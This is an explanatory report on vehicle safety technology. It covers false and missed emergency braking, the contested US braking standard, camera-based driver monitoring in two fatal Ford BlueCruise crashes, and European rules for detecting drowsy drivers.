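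Truck drivers have also described false braking in comments on a proposed rule for heavy vehicles. *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line, mentions the shadow of an overpass and guardrails on a curve as triggers. A shadow returns no radar echo, so that complaint points to the camera software, whereas a steel guardrail reflects radar strongly. *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, a Land Line opinion piece against such rules, describes a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway that made a truck jackknife and nearly hit the median.

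NHTSA's investigation of "phantom braking" in Teslas ended differently. It covered 695,000 vehicles, and the agency closed it on 2 July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The cars had slowed by 10 to 20 mph at highway speed while cruise control or one of Tesla's partial automation systems was on. They did not stop or leave their lane, and emergency braking was not involved.

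Complaints increased after Tesla dropped radar in 2021, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026). They also increased after Tesla announced a recall over phantom braking that year, and such publicity prompts people to complain, so the figures cannot show how much the missing radar contributed. Tesla changed the software in 2022. Complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, without Tesla restoring radar. The decline shows that software changes can reduce false slowdowns, but it does not show whether Tesla's cars now miss more real obstacles. NHTSA has asked Tesla about this in its investigation of crashes in poor visibility.

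### The federal braking standard

The United States had no minimum performance requirement for emergency braking when Ford built the two Mach-Es whose crashes the NTSB investigated. Ford's system did well in voluntary tests, but at speeds far below the 72 and 75 mph at which the cars crashed. The NTSB gives the following limits for a test car approaching a stopped one.

| Test | Highest speed |
|---|---|
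| NHTSA's consumer ratings | 25 mph for braking, 45 mph for the warning |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | 25 mph, raised to 43 mph in April 2025 |
| Euro NCAP, the European rating programme | 50 mph |
| Federal standard FMVSS 127 | 62 mph without contact; braking must activate up to 90 mph |

NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 in May 2024 and gave most carmakers until 1 September 2029 to comply. It applies to new cars and light trucks, which must avoid hitting a pedestrian at speeds up to about 45 mph. Its requirements also hold at night with low-beam headlights.

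The NTSB calculates that a vehicle doing 62 mph must start full braking at least 146 feet from a stopped car to avoid hitting it, about 1.6 seconds away at that speed. The software must therefore confirm the obstacle with four times as much time left before impact as when the stationary car in Philadelphia was first detected. Between 62 and 90 mph, the standard requires the brakes to activate but sets no minimum speed reduction, so a system that braked a moment before the crash would satisfy that part of the rule. If a car doing 74 mph began braking at 146 feet, it would hit the stopped car at about 39 mph. The NTSB cites a study that puts the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end impact at 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

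Carmakers opposed the standard from the start and petitioned against it. In response, NHTSA made small changes in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), mostly to the warning signals, but kept the speed requirements. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

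On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which model-year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. "The technology has not progressed as much as expected," said NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison. The notice, as quoted by Land Line, adds a commercial reason. Carmakers make engineering decisions years before a car goes on sale, and NHTSA fears that under the old deadline they might be unable to certify some models, and the law would then bar those models from sale.

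The proposal also adds procedures for checking that a braking system can detect its own malfunction and alert the driver. NHTSA is asking the public for data on false braking, the error carmakers stress most. John Bozzella, who leads the Alliance, said the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and confuse drivers without substantial changes, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French version of a Reuters report. His group calls the 62 mph requirement unrealistic.

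Safety groups oppose the delay. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls it unnecessary, since carmakers already had more than five years and 90% of new cars have some form of emergency braking. The group also finds it odd that the government is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. When the carmakers sued, Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* argued that NHTSA had already shown the standard to be feasible and that performance varied widely between models.

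The 90% figure does not settle the dispute, because it counts any system that passes a 25 mph test in daylight. NHTSA's new tests are more relevant, but its announcement does not include how many cars failed, at what speeds, or whether any passed every test. If some models passed every test, the carmakers' claim that the standard is impossible would be much weaker. The harm from delay is easier to estimate. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year once in full effect, though the gain would be smaller in the first years because only new cars have to comply.

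### Speed limits from signs and maps

Some cruise control systems adjust a car's speed to the posted limit. Ford's version, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, gets the limit from a stored map and from signs that the forward camera detects. If the two differ, the system uses the camera's number.

The work zone in Philadelphia shows why Ford might prefer the camera. The latest map available to Ford gave the road's normal limit of 55 mph, but road crews had posted 45 mph at four places in the last mile before the crash site. A camera can read a temporary sign on the day it goes up, before anyone has updated the map.

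But that crash does not show whether the preference works. The car records neither the limit it has detected nor whether the function is on. The NTSB inferred that the function was off because the car was doing 71 to 72 mph, and the function lets a driver go at most 20 mph over the limit, which would be 65 mph with a 45 mph limit. With the function on, the car could still have approached the stopped vehicles at 65 mph, or at 75 mph if it had used the map's limit of 55. The driver's 20 mph margin therefore adds twice as much speed here as using the map's limit instead of the camera's.

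A camera can miss a sign behind a truck or read one that applies only to an exit lane. Someone can also alter a sign on purpose. Researchers have long shown that printed patches or stickers can make sign-recognition software overlook a sign or detect one that isn't there, but mostly with software they could examine or had trained themselves.

Wang and colleagues tested such attacks on commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS security conference, 2025). Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but most did not carry over to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested.

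One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign once they recognise it and keep it until the car has passed its position, even if later images do not show it. Laboratory studies often measure the share of single images in which an attack succeeds, which is a poor guide to how well the attack would work on such a system. Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign in 90% of images and the car takes 40 images on its approach. If the images were independent, the chance of hiding the sign in all of them would be about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰). Successive images resemble one another, so the real chance is higher, but the attacker still has to hide the sign throughout the approach. Making a false sign appear is easier, because the system may store it after a single wrong recognition.

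The memory compares the camera only with its own earlier images, so it offers no protection once it has stored a false reading. A map could protect against this. If the camera read 85 mph where the map lists 55, the difference alone would be a reason for doubt, but a rule that always prefers the camera discards that evidence.

### Choosing a rule for conflicts

If a carmaker used the lower of the two limits instead, the car would use the 45 mph limit in the Philadelphia work zone, and an altered sign could no longer raise the limit above the map's. But if the camera read a 35 mph sign meant for an exit ramp, or the map kept a limit from roadworks that ended months ago, the car would slow down on an open motorway. The lower-limit rule would reduce speeding but cause more false braking, much as Ford's rule for emergency braking reduces false braking but causes more misses.

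Software can do better than a fixed rule if it has evidence about which source is wrong at that moment. For speed limits, this could be the age of the map or the distance since the last sign, and for emergency braking it could be the light level. In the invented example above, the radar flags 90 stopped cars and 10,000 harmless objects. By day, the camera software misses 27 of those cars and does not flag 9,950 of the harmless objects, so the objects that only the radar flags include about 369 harmless ones for every stopped car. At night, when the camera software detects only 30% of stopped cars, the ratio falls to about 158 to one. When the camera detects nothing at night, that is weaker evidence of a clear road than it is by day, but the radar's false alarms still far outnumber the stopped cars.

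With those odds, an emergency stop on radar alone is hard to justify, though a gentle slowdown might be. A car braking from 72 mph at 2 m/s² over 100 metres would slow to 56 mph. That loss of speed is similar to those in the Tesla complaints that NHTSA judged a low hazard, whereas full stops by heavy trucks led to crashes. But drivers would probably not tolerate 158 needless slowdowns for each real stopped car. A radar with finer resolution that flagged 0.1% of harmless objects instead of 1% would cut that number to about 16. These figures assume that the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons, but often they don't. Heavy spray, for example, can block a camera's view and weaken radar at the same time.

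## The driver-facing camera: two fatal Ford BlueCruise crashes

When radar and the forward camera both miss a stopped car, as they did in Philadelphia, only the driver can prevent the crash. Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, uses a driver-facing camera to check that the driver is watching the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise hit stationary cars within eight days of each other, killing three people. The driver-facing camera was working in both cars, and the software rated both drivers as attentive throughout the last five seconds before impact, but neither driver braked or steered.

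### From eye angles to gaze zones

To work out where a person is looking, software needs the position of the eyes and the direction they point. It estimates the position and tilt of the head from landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. To find the direction of the eyes, trackers commonly compare the centre of the pupil with the small reflection of the infrared lamp on the eyeball, because the pupil moves when the eye turns and the reflection hardly does. The software then calculates a straight line from the eyes into the cabin and checks which zone it meets.

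Ford's tracker has a maximum error of 4.1 degrees, according to the NTSB. In the agency's test car, the lower edge of the windshield zone was 36 inches from the driver's eyes. At that distance, the error shifts the estimated point of gaze by 36 × tan 4.1°, or 2.6 inches, so the software can confuse the windshield with the instruments just below it when the driver looks near the edge. At 100 metres, the same error is about 7 metres, or roughly two lanes. The camera can therefore show that a driver is facing the road, but not which vehicle they are looking at.

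After a driver has looked away from the windshield zone for five seconds, a message appears on the instrument display. If the driver is looking at the instruments, a chime follows three seconds later unless they look up. If they are looking anywhere else, the chime sounds with the message. At 75 mph, a car travels about 167 metres in five seconds and 267 metres in eight.

A 0.2-second forward look usually resets the timer. Ford told the NTSB that the software requires a longer look after warning a driver for looking far from the road, such as at the floor, but described such cases as atypical. The system does not try to detect drowsiness or drunkenness.

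### San Antonio: one second in five

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 at 75 mph, with directions to a charging station on his central screen. His car hit a Honda CR-V that was stationary in his lane, killing its driver. Investigators could not establish why the Honda had stopped. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and the Honda was in his line of sight for about 12 seconds before the crash.

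The car's monitoring module stored five gaze readings a second for the last five seconds. The table shows the sequence, with distances calculated from the recorded speed of 74.7 mph.

| Driver looked at | Duration | Distance to the Honda when the look began | Ford's timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 167 m | reached 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 120 m | reset |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 107 m | reached 1.6 s |
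| Road | 0.4 s | 53 m | reset |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 40 m | reached 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m | reset |

The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen and one looking at the road. (The NTSB's factual summary puts the forward looks at no more than 0.4 seconds in total, but the looks in its sequence add up to one second, the figure the NTSB uses in its analysis.) Each forward look reset the timer, so it never got a third of the way to a warning, unless the first look at the screen began before the recording. The software rated the driver as attentive with medium to high confidence.

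The gaze readings appear to be right. The driver told Ford that he might have glanced at the screen, and he told police about the Honda, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." A photograph that the module saved two seconds before impact shows his head facing forward and turned slightly to the right when, according to the gaze record, his eyes were on the screen. Software that used only head position might have placed his gaze on the road.

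The system wrongly treated 0.2 seconds as enough time to check the road. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people watched short clips of driving scenes, half of them containing a hazard. Younger participants needed about 0.25 seconds to spot the hazards with 80% accuracy, and older ones needed about 0.45 seconds. Ford's reset is shorter than both, even though participants expected a hazard in half the clips. In a later study, only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and participants with brief viewing times missed sudden, obvious ones in 57% of trials. Those conditions are closer to driving on an empty motorway at night.

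Drivers also respond more slowly after looking away for longer. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, also cited by the NTSB, drivers looked at a display inside the car, and a hazard sometimes appeared as they looked up, about 2.5 seconds from collision. After looking at the display for less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. After looking at it for more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often.

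With the reaction time and braking assumed in the glare calculations above (1.5 seconds and 7 m/s²), a car at 74.7 mph needs about 130 metres to stop. If the driver had recognised the Honda at the start of his first recorded look at the road, 120 metres away, he could have cut the impact speed to about 26 mph. If he had recognised it only at his next forward look, at 53 metres, he would barely have started braking before the collision. The first look lasted 0.4 seconds, which made it hard to recognise that the Honda was not moving. The main cue was the car's growth in his view, and a car 1.8 metres wide would have grown by only about a tenth of a degree during that look.

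Ford's system had warned him with a chime 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. At the second warning, the Honda was 267 metres away and already visible, so there was time to stop. The warning ended before the five-second recording began, which means his eyes had returned to the windshield at least briefly. He then looked back at the screen.

From these warnings and the final five seconds, the NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which is probably too high for the evidence it cites. The look that triggered the warning 29 seconds before the crash must have begun at least five seconds earlier, so most of it falls outside the 30 seconds. The looks that the data show within that period total 10 to 13 seconds, though he may have looked away at other times.

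### Philadelphia: eyes forward, phone in hand

Eight days later, at 3:16 am, a 23-year-old woman was at the wheel of the Mach-E that hit a stopped car in the Philadelphia work zone. Two men who had been in the stationary cars died. The monitoring software recorded her gaze on the windshield for the full five seconds before impact and rated her attentive with high confidence. It had last warned her 26 seconds before the crash, and three seconds after that warning it recorded her eyes on the road.

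The saved photograph shows her sitting upright with both eyes open. At the top of the picture, her left thumb is wrapped around a dark object with a straight lower edge, which the NTSB thinks was probably a phone. Phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but investigators could not check whether she was using an app because they never got access to the phone. The NTSB also estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment.

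On 21 November 2024, investigators re-enacted the scene at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, to find out whether Ford's software could mistake a look at a phone for a look at the road. They sat a man in a parked 2022 Mach-E and adjusted the steering column, his posture and his hands until the live camera picture matched the photograph from the crash. He held a 6-by-3-inch phone above the steering wheel, first sideways and then upright, with little of it visible to the camera.

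The investigators also stuck markers on both sides of the car, 2.6 to 3 inches above and below the lower edge of the windshield zone. At that distance, the tracker's maximum error alone could not put a look at a marker in the wrong zone. They put another marker on top of the steering wheel. The man looked at each target and said "done", and the investigators noted the zone the software reported.

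| Where the man looked | No phone | Phone sideways | Phone upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windshield markers, left and right | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Marker below windshield, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Marker below windshield, left | Instruments | Switched between instruments and windshield | Instruments |
| Top of steering wheel | Instruments | Hidden by phone | Hidden by phone |
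| Phone | Not applicable | Windshield | Windshield |

The software put the markers in the right zones except once, when the man had to move his head to see past the sideways phone. It put the phone in the windshield zone in both positions. When he looked at the bare top of the wheel, the software placed his gaze on the instruments, but a phone held there extends up into the driver's view of the road.

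A gaze angle shows which direction the driver is looking but not how far away they are focusing. The line from the driver's eyes to the phone continues through the windshield, so the angle is the same whether the driver is reading a message or watching the traffic beyond the phone. The camera is on the steering column and points up at the driver's face, so it could not capture an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

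In principle, software could use the angle between the two eyes to estimate how far away a driver is looking. The eyes typically turn inward by a total of about 9 degrees to look at a phone 40 centimetres away, compared with less than a tenth of a degree for a car 50 metres ahead. But if the measured angle of each eye can be off by 4.1 degrees, the errors can add up to 8.2 degrees, almost the whole difference. A camera mounted higher in the cabin, where it can see the driver's hands, would be a more direct solution.

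The test involved one man in a parked car, and he was three inches taller than the driver in the crash. It shows that she could have used her phone without setting off a warning, but not that she did. If she failed to react mainly because of alcohol, she may have been looking past the phone at the road without taking it in. The "attentive" rating was wrong in either case, but a camera that recognised phones would help only with phone use.

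Ford's gaze data were good in both crashes, but the conclusions drawn from them were invalid, and a more precise gaze tracker would not have fixed either error. Correcting the San Antonio error would require a different rule for interpreting the same readings. The Philadelphia error is harder to correct because the readings lacked the information needed to distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road.

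### Stricter limits in Europe

Euro NCAP gives its top safety ratings only to cars whose monitoring tracks the driver's eyes and head. The NTSB compares Euro NCAP's criteria with Ford's.

| | Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP, protocol of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 s | Warning after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks | Not counted | 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Forward look that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
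| Phone in hand | Not detected | Detection required |

The three-second limit alone would not have changed the last five seconds in San Antonio, because the longest recorded look away was 1.6 seconds. Euro NCAP's count of repeated looks away is more relevant. None of the three forward looks would have reset it, and it would have reached at least four seconds by the crash.

The count might have reached ten, depending on what the driver did just before the recording began. If he looked at the road for two seconds after the warning, the count restarted and no further warning was due. Otherwise, the five or eight seconds that had led to the warning still counted. If it was eight, the count would have reached ten about 2.6 seconds before impact, too late for him to stop. The NTSB says only that the lack of such a count "may have been a factor".

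Even this criterion allows a lot of inattention. A driver who kept looking at the screen for four seconds in five, as the San Antonio driver did, would get a warning after 12.5 seconds. At his speed, the car would have covered more than 400 metres by then, and the driver would have looked at the road for only 2.5 seconds.

A much stricter limit would produce false alarms. In the simulator study by Halin and colleagues described earlier, drivers with no arithmetic to do still looked away from the centre of the road about 24% of the time, or about 7 seconds in every 30. Some of that looking around is part of careful driving. The centre of the road is a smaller area than Ford's windshield zone, so the figures are not directly comparable.

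Euro NCAP also requires cars to detect a phone at the sides of the steering wheel, between 9 and 11 o'clock or 1 and 3 o'clock. By the NTSB's description of the test, even the highest position is below the driver's view through the windshield. The phone in the re-enactment was in that view, so a car could meet the requirement and still misread a phone held as in the Philadelphia crash.

European law has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The requirement covers ordinary driving as well as partial automation, whereas Ford's camera monitored the driver only while BlueCruise was on. At motorway speed, the law's 3.5-second limit is stricter than Ford's timer but looser than Euro NCAP's. Every recorded look in the San Antonio crash lasted less than half that long.

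The United States has no such requirement. NHTSA's 2013 guidelines advise designing in-car devices so that each look away from the road lasts less than two seconds, and every recorded look in San Antonio met that limit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers, began rating partial automation in 2024. Its testers check how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, and whether it notices a driver holding a phone-sized rectangular object.

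The IIHS and Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably compared with rival systems. Ford cites such results in its defence, writing in *BlueCruise technology designed for trust driver collaboration* that outside groups have ranked the system at the top for "keeping the driver engaged". BlueCruise can rank highly and still have the faults the NTSB found, because the ranking is relative to other current systems, which may be worse.

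### Hands on the wheel

Before driver-facing cameras became common, carmakers inferred drivers' attention from steering torque. The NTSB's investigation of a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016 showed how little steering torque could establish about attention. The partial automation had been on for 37 minutes, and the car had detected torque from the driver for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of that time.

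In hands-on mode, Ford's system monitors both steering input and gaze, and it warns the driver after 15 seconds without steering input. In hands-free mode, the driver has to apply torque to the steering wheel only to switch the system on. After that, the car relies on the camera, as it did in both crashes.

The NTSB considers camera and torque monitoring together better than torque alone, because a camera directly shows where the driver is looking. Torque monitoring would probably have added little in these two cases. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the car twice prompted the driver to put his hands on the wheel when it left hands-free mode. He did so within two seconds each time, but still looked at the screen later. The Philadelphia driver seems to have been resting her forearms on the wheel, which a torque sensor could register as steering.

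Ford has made a stronger claim for the camera in Europe. In an October 2023 presentation on the system's approval there, Nold (2023), of Ford's European driver assistance group, argued that torque sensing plus gaze monitoring was as safe as the UN steering regulation requires. One reason was that gaze monitoring forces the driver to look at the road at all times. The Dearborn test contradicts this for the 2022 car, since the man could look at a phone indefinitely without the software detecting it.

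### Do warnings change what drivers do?

Monitoring can only make driving safer if drivers respond to it, and there is little field evidence on whether they do. Studies that recorded everyday driving found that people handled phones and in-car devices more, and looked away from the road for longer, with partial automation on. Owners of three makes surveyed by IIHS also believed that such activities were safer with the system on. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% depending on the make. These findings, which the NTSB summarises, show why cars need monitoring, but none of the studies measured whether camera warnings lead drivers to watch the road more.

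The closest evidence is about systems that monitor steering-wheel torque. In a study of ordinary driving by Mueller and colleagues (2025), drivers using a system that requires hands on the wheel got a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Warnings this frequent could mean that the monitoring often catches inattentive drivers, or that drivers have learned to wait for the warning, touch the wheel and carry on.

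Drivers may also learn from the warnings where the camera is weak. Ford's *Why am I getting a Watch the Road warning with BlueCruise* lists looking down at the lap, such as at a phone, among the main triggers. A driver who raises the phone to the top of the wheel gets fewer warnings without paying any more attention. The NTSB suspects that the Philadelphia driver held her phone that way to avoid warnings.

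Ford already collects data that could help to answer the question. A random selection of its cars sends the company a record whenever the driver's gaze moves on or off the road or a warning sounds. Ford could use these records to compare how long drivers look away before and after a warning, and to check whether they look away less after months of use. A trial that randomly gave some cars a stricter timer would provide better evidence by separating the effect of the warnings from differences between drivers. Gaze records alone would still count a driver looking at a raised phone as watching the road.

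### Recommendations and replies

The NTSB, which can recommend changes but not order them, asked Ford on 31 March 2026 to change the driver monitoring in its new vehicles. It said the software should warn drivers about short looks away that add up, and tell whether they are looking at the road or at an object in front of it. Warnings should reach drivers through more than one sense, such as sight and hearing, and be timed to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. The agency also asked NHTSA to require these changes in all new cars with partial automation.

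In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked for replies within 90 days. Its recommendation to Ford covers only new vehicles, though Ford counted 1.2 million cars with BlueCruise on the road in early 2026. A longer reset time would need no new hardware, so Ford could in principle apply it to existing cars too.

Ford said publicly that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). The claim about defects is consistent with the NTSB's findings, because the camera and the timer worked as Ford had designed them and the agency criticized the design.

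CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* (2026) includes a longer version of the statement, which calls alcohol impairment a key factor in the crashes. That is fair for Philadelphia, but in San Antonio police found no sign that the Ford driver had been drinking. The driver of the stationary Honda was intoxicated, which may explain why the car was there but not why the Ford's software gave no warning in the last five seconds before the crash.

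NHTSA began investigating BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in January 2025. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es and four frontal collisions, including the two fatal ones. It mainly concerns how the system detects stationary vehicles, but the agency also plans to evaluate whether drivers can respond when a situation exceeds the system's limits. In June 2025 NHTSA (2025) sent Ford another request for information.

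Ford told the regulator that its safeguards had worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse, according to Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. It also said that the system is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention". The monitoring is supposed to ensure that drivers pay attention, so this claim does not show that the monitoring is adequate. Ford had early signs of difficulty from a trial before launch, in which 80% of participants using General Motors' competing system missed important cues when the automation switched off. Ford says that it redesigned its displays and warnings in response to such results.

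The cars in the two crashes ran BlueCruise 1.0. The latest version is 1.4, and drivers have now covered a billion hands-free miles with the system, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. In December 2026 Ford announced a second generation for an electric pickup, which will handle merges and interchanges from on-ramp to off-ramp while the driver supervises, according to Levin's *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*. Longer stretches without intervention may make supervision harder. In one field study cited by the NTSB, drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with a carmaker's newer system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with its older one.

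## Detecting a sleepy driver: European rules and Tesla's cabin camera

Ford's BlueCruise camera checks where drivers are looking but doesn't try to judge whether they are sleepy. Since July 2022 the European Commission has required drowsiness warnings in the EU, at first in new models and now in all new cars, vans, buses and trucks that can exceed 70 km/h. It estimates that fatigue plays a part in 10% to 25% of road crashes in the EU. British police recorded fatigue as a factor in only 3.3% of fatal collisions. In *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, a review for Britain's vehicle standards agency, Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) say this is almost certainly an underestimate, because investigators struggle to establish after a crash whether a driver was tired.

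Detecting sleepiness during the drive is also hard because no sensor measures it. Software has to infer it from measurable signs that tend to change as people tire but also change for other reasons.

### Steering, eyelids and the clock

A rested driver makes small steering corrections almost constantly, while a sleepy driver makes fewer, lets the car drift and then corrects with a large, fast movement. Cars already have a steering angle sensor for stability control, so software can look for this pattern at little extra cost. It can also use the forward camera to measure how much the car wanders between the lane markings, as Volvo did in the first such system in a production car. But wind gusts, ruts in the road and a driver who is eating can also make a car wander, and bends and junctions in town make the pattern hard to detect. The Commission therefore requires the system to switch on only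 above 70 km/h.

Under partial automation, steering no longer shows whether the driver is alert, because lane centring can keep the car in the middle of its lane even if the driver is asleep. The car then needs a sensor that observes the driver.

Cameras mostly measure the eyelids. The usual measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time, typically over a minute, in which the eyes are at least 80% closed. Fifteen ordinary blinks of 0.2 seconds each take up at most 3 seconds, or 5% of the minute, while heavy eyelids can push PERCLOS well above 10%. Squinting into low sun also raises it, as does looking down, which lowers the upper eyelid. Some people nod off with their eyes partly open, which keeps PERCLOS low.

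PERCLOS is also slow to detect sudden sleep. If the software warns at 15%, a driver whose eyes suddenly fall shut may have them closed for up to nine seconds before the warning. At 110 km/h, the car travels 275 metres in that time. The software therefore also has to time individual eye closures.

Blinks get longer with fatigue, from a few tenths of a second to half a second or more, which can be an early sign of sleepiness. A camera that takes 60 images a second captures a 0.2-second blink in 12 images, enough to time it, but one that takes 15 captures it in only 3. A quick glance down at the speedometer can look like a slow blink, and dry eyes or contact lenses change how people blink even when they are wide awake.

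Many systems also use the time of day and the length of the drive, which change the base rate of sleepiness but don't measure the driver's own condition. Suppose a steering pattern is three times as common in sleepy drivers as in alert ones. If 1% of drivers on the road at noon are sleepy, the pattern raises the probability that a given driver is sleepy to about 3%. If 10% are sleepy at 4 am, it raises the probability to 25%. The time of day doesn't account for exceptions such as a night-shift worker who slept all day.

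### Asking drivers how sleepy they are

The usual ground truth for these systems is the driver's own rating on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), the nine-point scale the Commission uses as its reference. A rating of 7 means the driver is sleepy but needs no effort to stay awake, 8 means the driver needs some effort, and 9 means the driver is fighting sleep.

People differ in what they call "some effort" to stay awake, and sleepiness may impair their judgement. Being questioned can also wake them up. The ratings are also infrequent. The Commission has carmakers ask participants for a rating about every five minutes and apply each answer to the previous five. A car at 110 km/h travels about 9 km in that time, but a microsleep, a lapse of a few seconds, can end in a crash within 100 metres.

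Carmakers can collect the ratings in a simulator or on a real road. In a simulator, participants know that falling asleep cannot hurt them, which may change how hard they try to stay awake. On a real road, a safety driver has to take over once the participant can no longer control the car safely, and that participant is not allowed to drive again in the test. Road tests therefore contain little data on the most dangerous stage of sleepiness.

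Optalert's *Driver drowsiness ground truths compared* describes drivers' self-ratings of sleepiness as correlating only "somewhat" with risk. Optalert sells a rival scale based on eyelid movements, so it stands to gain from this criticism, but the criticism is reasonable.

The Commission accepts other reference measures of sleepiness if the carmaker shows that they match the KSS. These include brain-wave recordings, PERCLOS (the share of time the eyes are mostly closed), and ratings of video by at least three sleep experts working independently. PERCLOS is a questionable reference for a camera that already uses eyelid closure, because the test would mostly show that two eyelid measurements agree, and squinting could register as sleepiness in both.

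### The European pass mark

The car must warn the driver at level 8 or above on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) and may do so at level 7. No machine can imitate a sleepy human, so the Commission leaves the main test to the manufacturer, which submits its results to the approval authority. The test needs at least ten participants who had no part in developing the system, and each must contribute at least one correct warning or one missed one.

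The manufacturer calculates the sensitivity for each participant and averages the results. The average must exceed 40% in a simulator, or about 35% on an open road. The manufacturer may instead show that the lower bound of the 90% confidence interval is above 20%, or 17.5% on an open road. According to the Commission, this means that 95% of participants have a sensitivity above 20%. The Commission prefers this criterion because it favours systems that work for everyone. A participant with a single sleepy episode scores either 0% or 100%, so results from a small test vary widely and the average is usually the easier criterion to meet.

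Ten participants are too few to measure sensitivity well. If each has one sleepy episode on an open road, four correct warnings are enough to pass. A system that detects only 25% of episodes on average would then pass about 22% of the time.

The scoring also favours the system in borderline cases. A warning counts as correct if the participant's previous or next rating is 7 or higher, but silence during a drive that peaks at 7 does not count as a miss, because the car only has to warn at 8.

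Suppose ten participants each do one drive that peaks at 7 and one that reaches 8 and stays there. The system warns five participants in the milder drive and two others in the sleepier one. The first five score 50%, the next two score 100% and the remaining three score 0%, for an average of 45%. The system passes, although it detected only two of the ten episodes that required a warning.

The Commission defines false alarms and requires manufacturers in general terms to minimise errors, but it sets no limit on false alarms. Whether a system passes depends only on its sensitivity, so a device that sounded a warning every five minutes would reach 100% sensitivity. The table shows what a system with 40% sensitivity might do in 1,000 motorway trips if the driver became dangerously sleepy in 20 of them. The trip counts and the 5% false alarm rate are invented.

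| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepy driver | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Alert driver | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 57 | 943 | 1,000 |

Only 14% of warnings go to sleepy drivers. The warnings may still be worthwhile if an unnecessary suggestion to take a break does little harm. When the system is silent, the chance that the driver is sleepy falls only from 2% to 1.3%, so silence is not a reliable sign that the driver is fit to continue.

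Approval authorities' testing organisations check the manufacturer's report and may inspect the raw data. They also run a test themselves, but the manufacturer writes the protocol, which must be designed to trigger a warning. If no warning comes, they may repeat the test up to twice. The test shows that the alarm works, but the evidence that it responds to sleepiness comes from the manufacturer.

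The Commission deliberately set a low pass mark. It cites the "relative immaturity" of the technology and says it chose a level that carmakers could reach. A steering-based system that detects 40% of sleepy episodes is better than none, and a stricter rule might have kept such systems off the market.

In March 2026, the UN forum that writes international vehicle regulations voted 35 to none to adopt a drowsiness rule based on the European approach, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*.

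### What Euro NCAP adds

The rating programme Euro NCAP builds on the EU rules and looks at what happens after drowsiness begins. Its guidance to carmakers (Euro NCAP, 2022) listed drowsiness, microsleep, sleep and an unresponsive driver as separate items to score. It also asked carmakers to cover "noise variables", conditions that can disturb the measurement.

Euro NCAP's (2024) draft driver engagement protocol for 2026 defines sleep as unconsciousness from fatigue lasting more than a few seconds. It also describes a "high sensitivity mode", in which the car's safety systems warn or intervene earlier to compensate for the driver's state. This makes better use of an uncertain drowsiness estimate than a chime alone, because an alert driver who was wrongly flagged would hardly notice a lower threshold for collision warnings.

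### Narrow eyes, glasses and faces outside the training data

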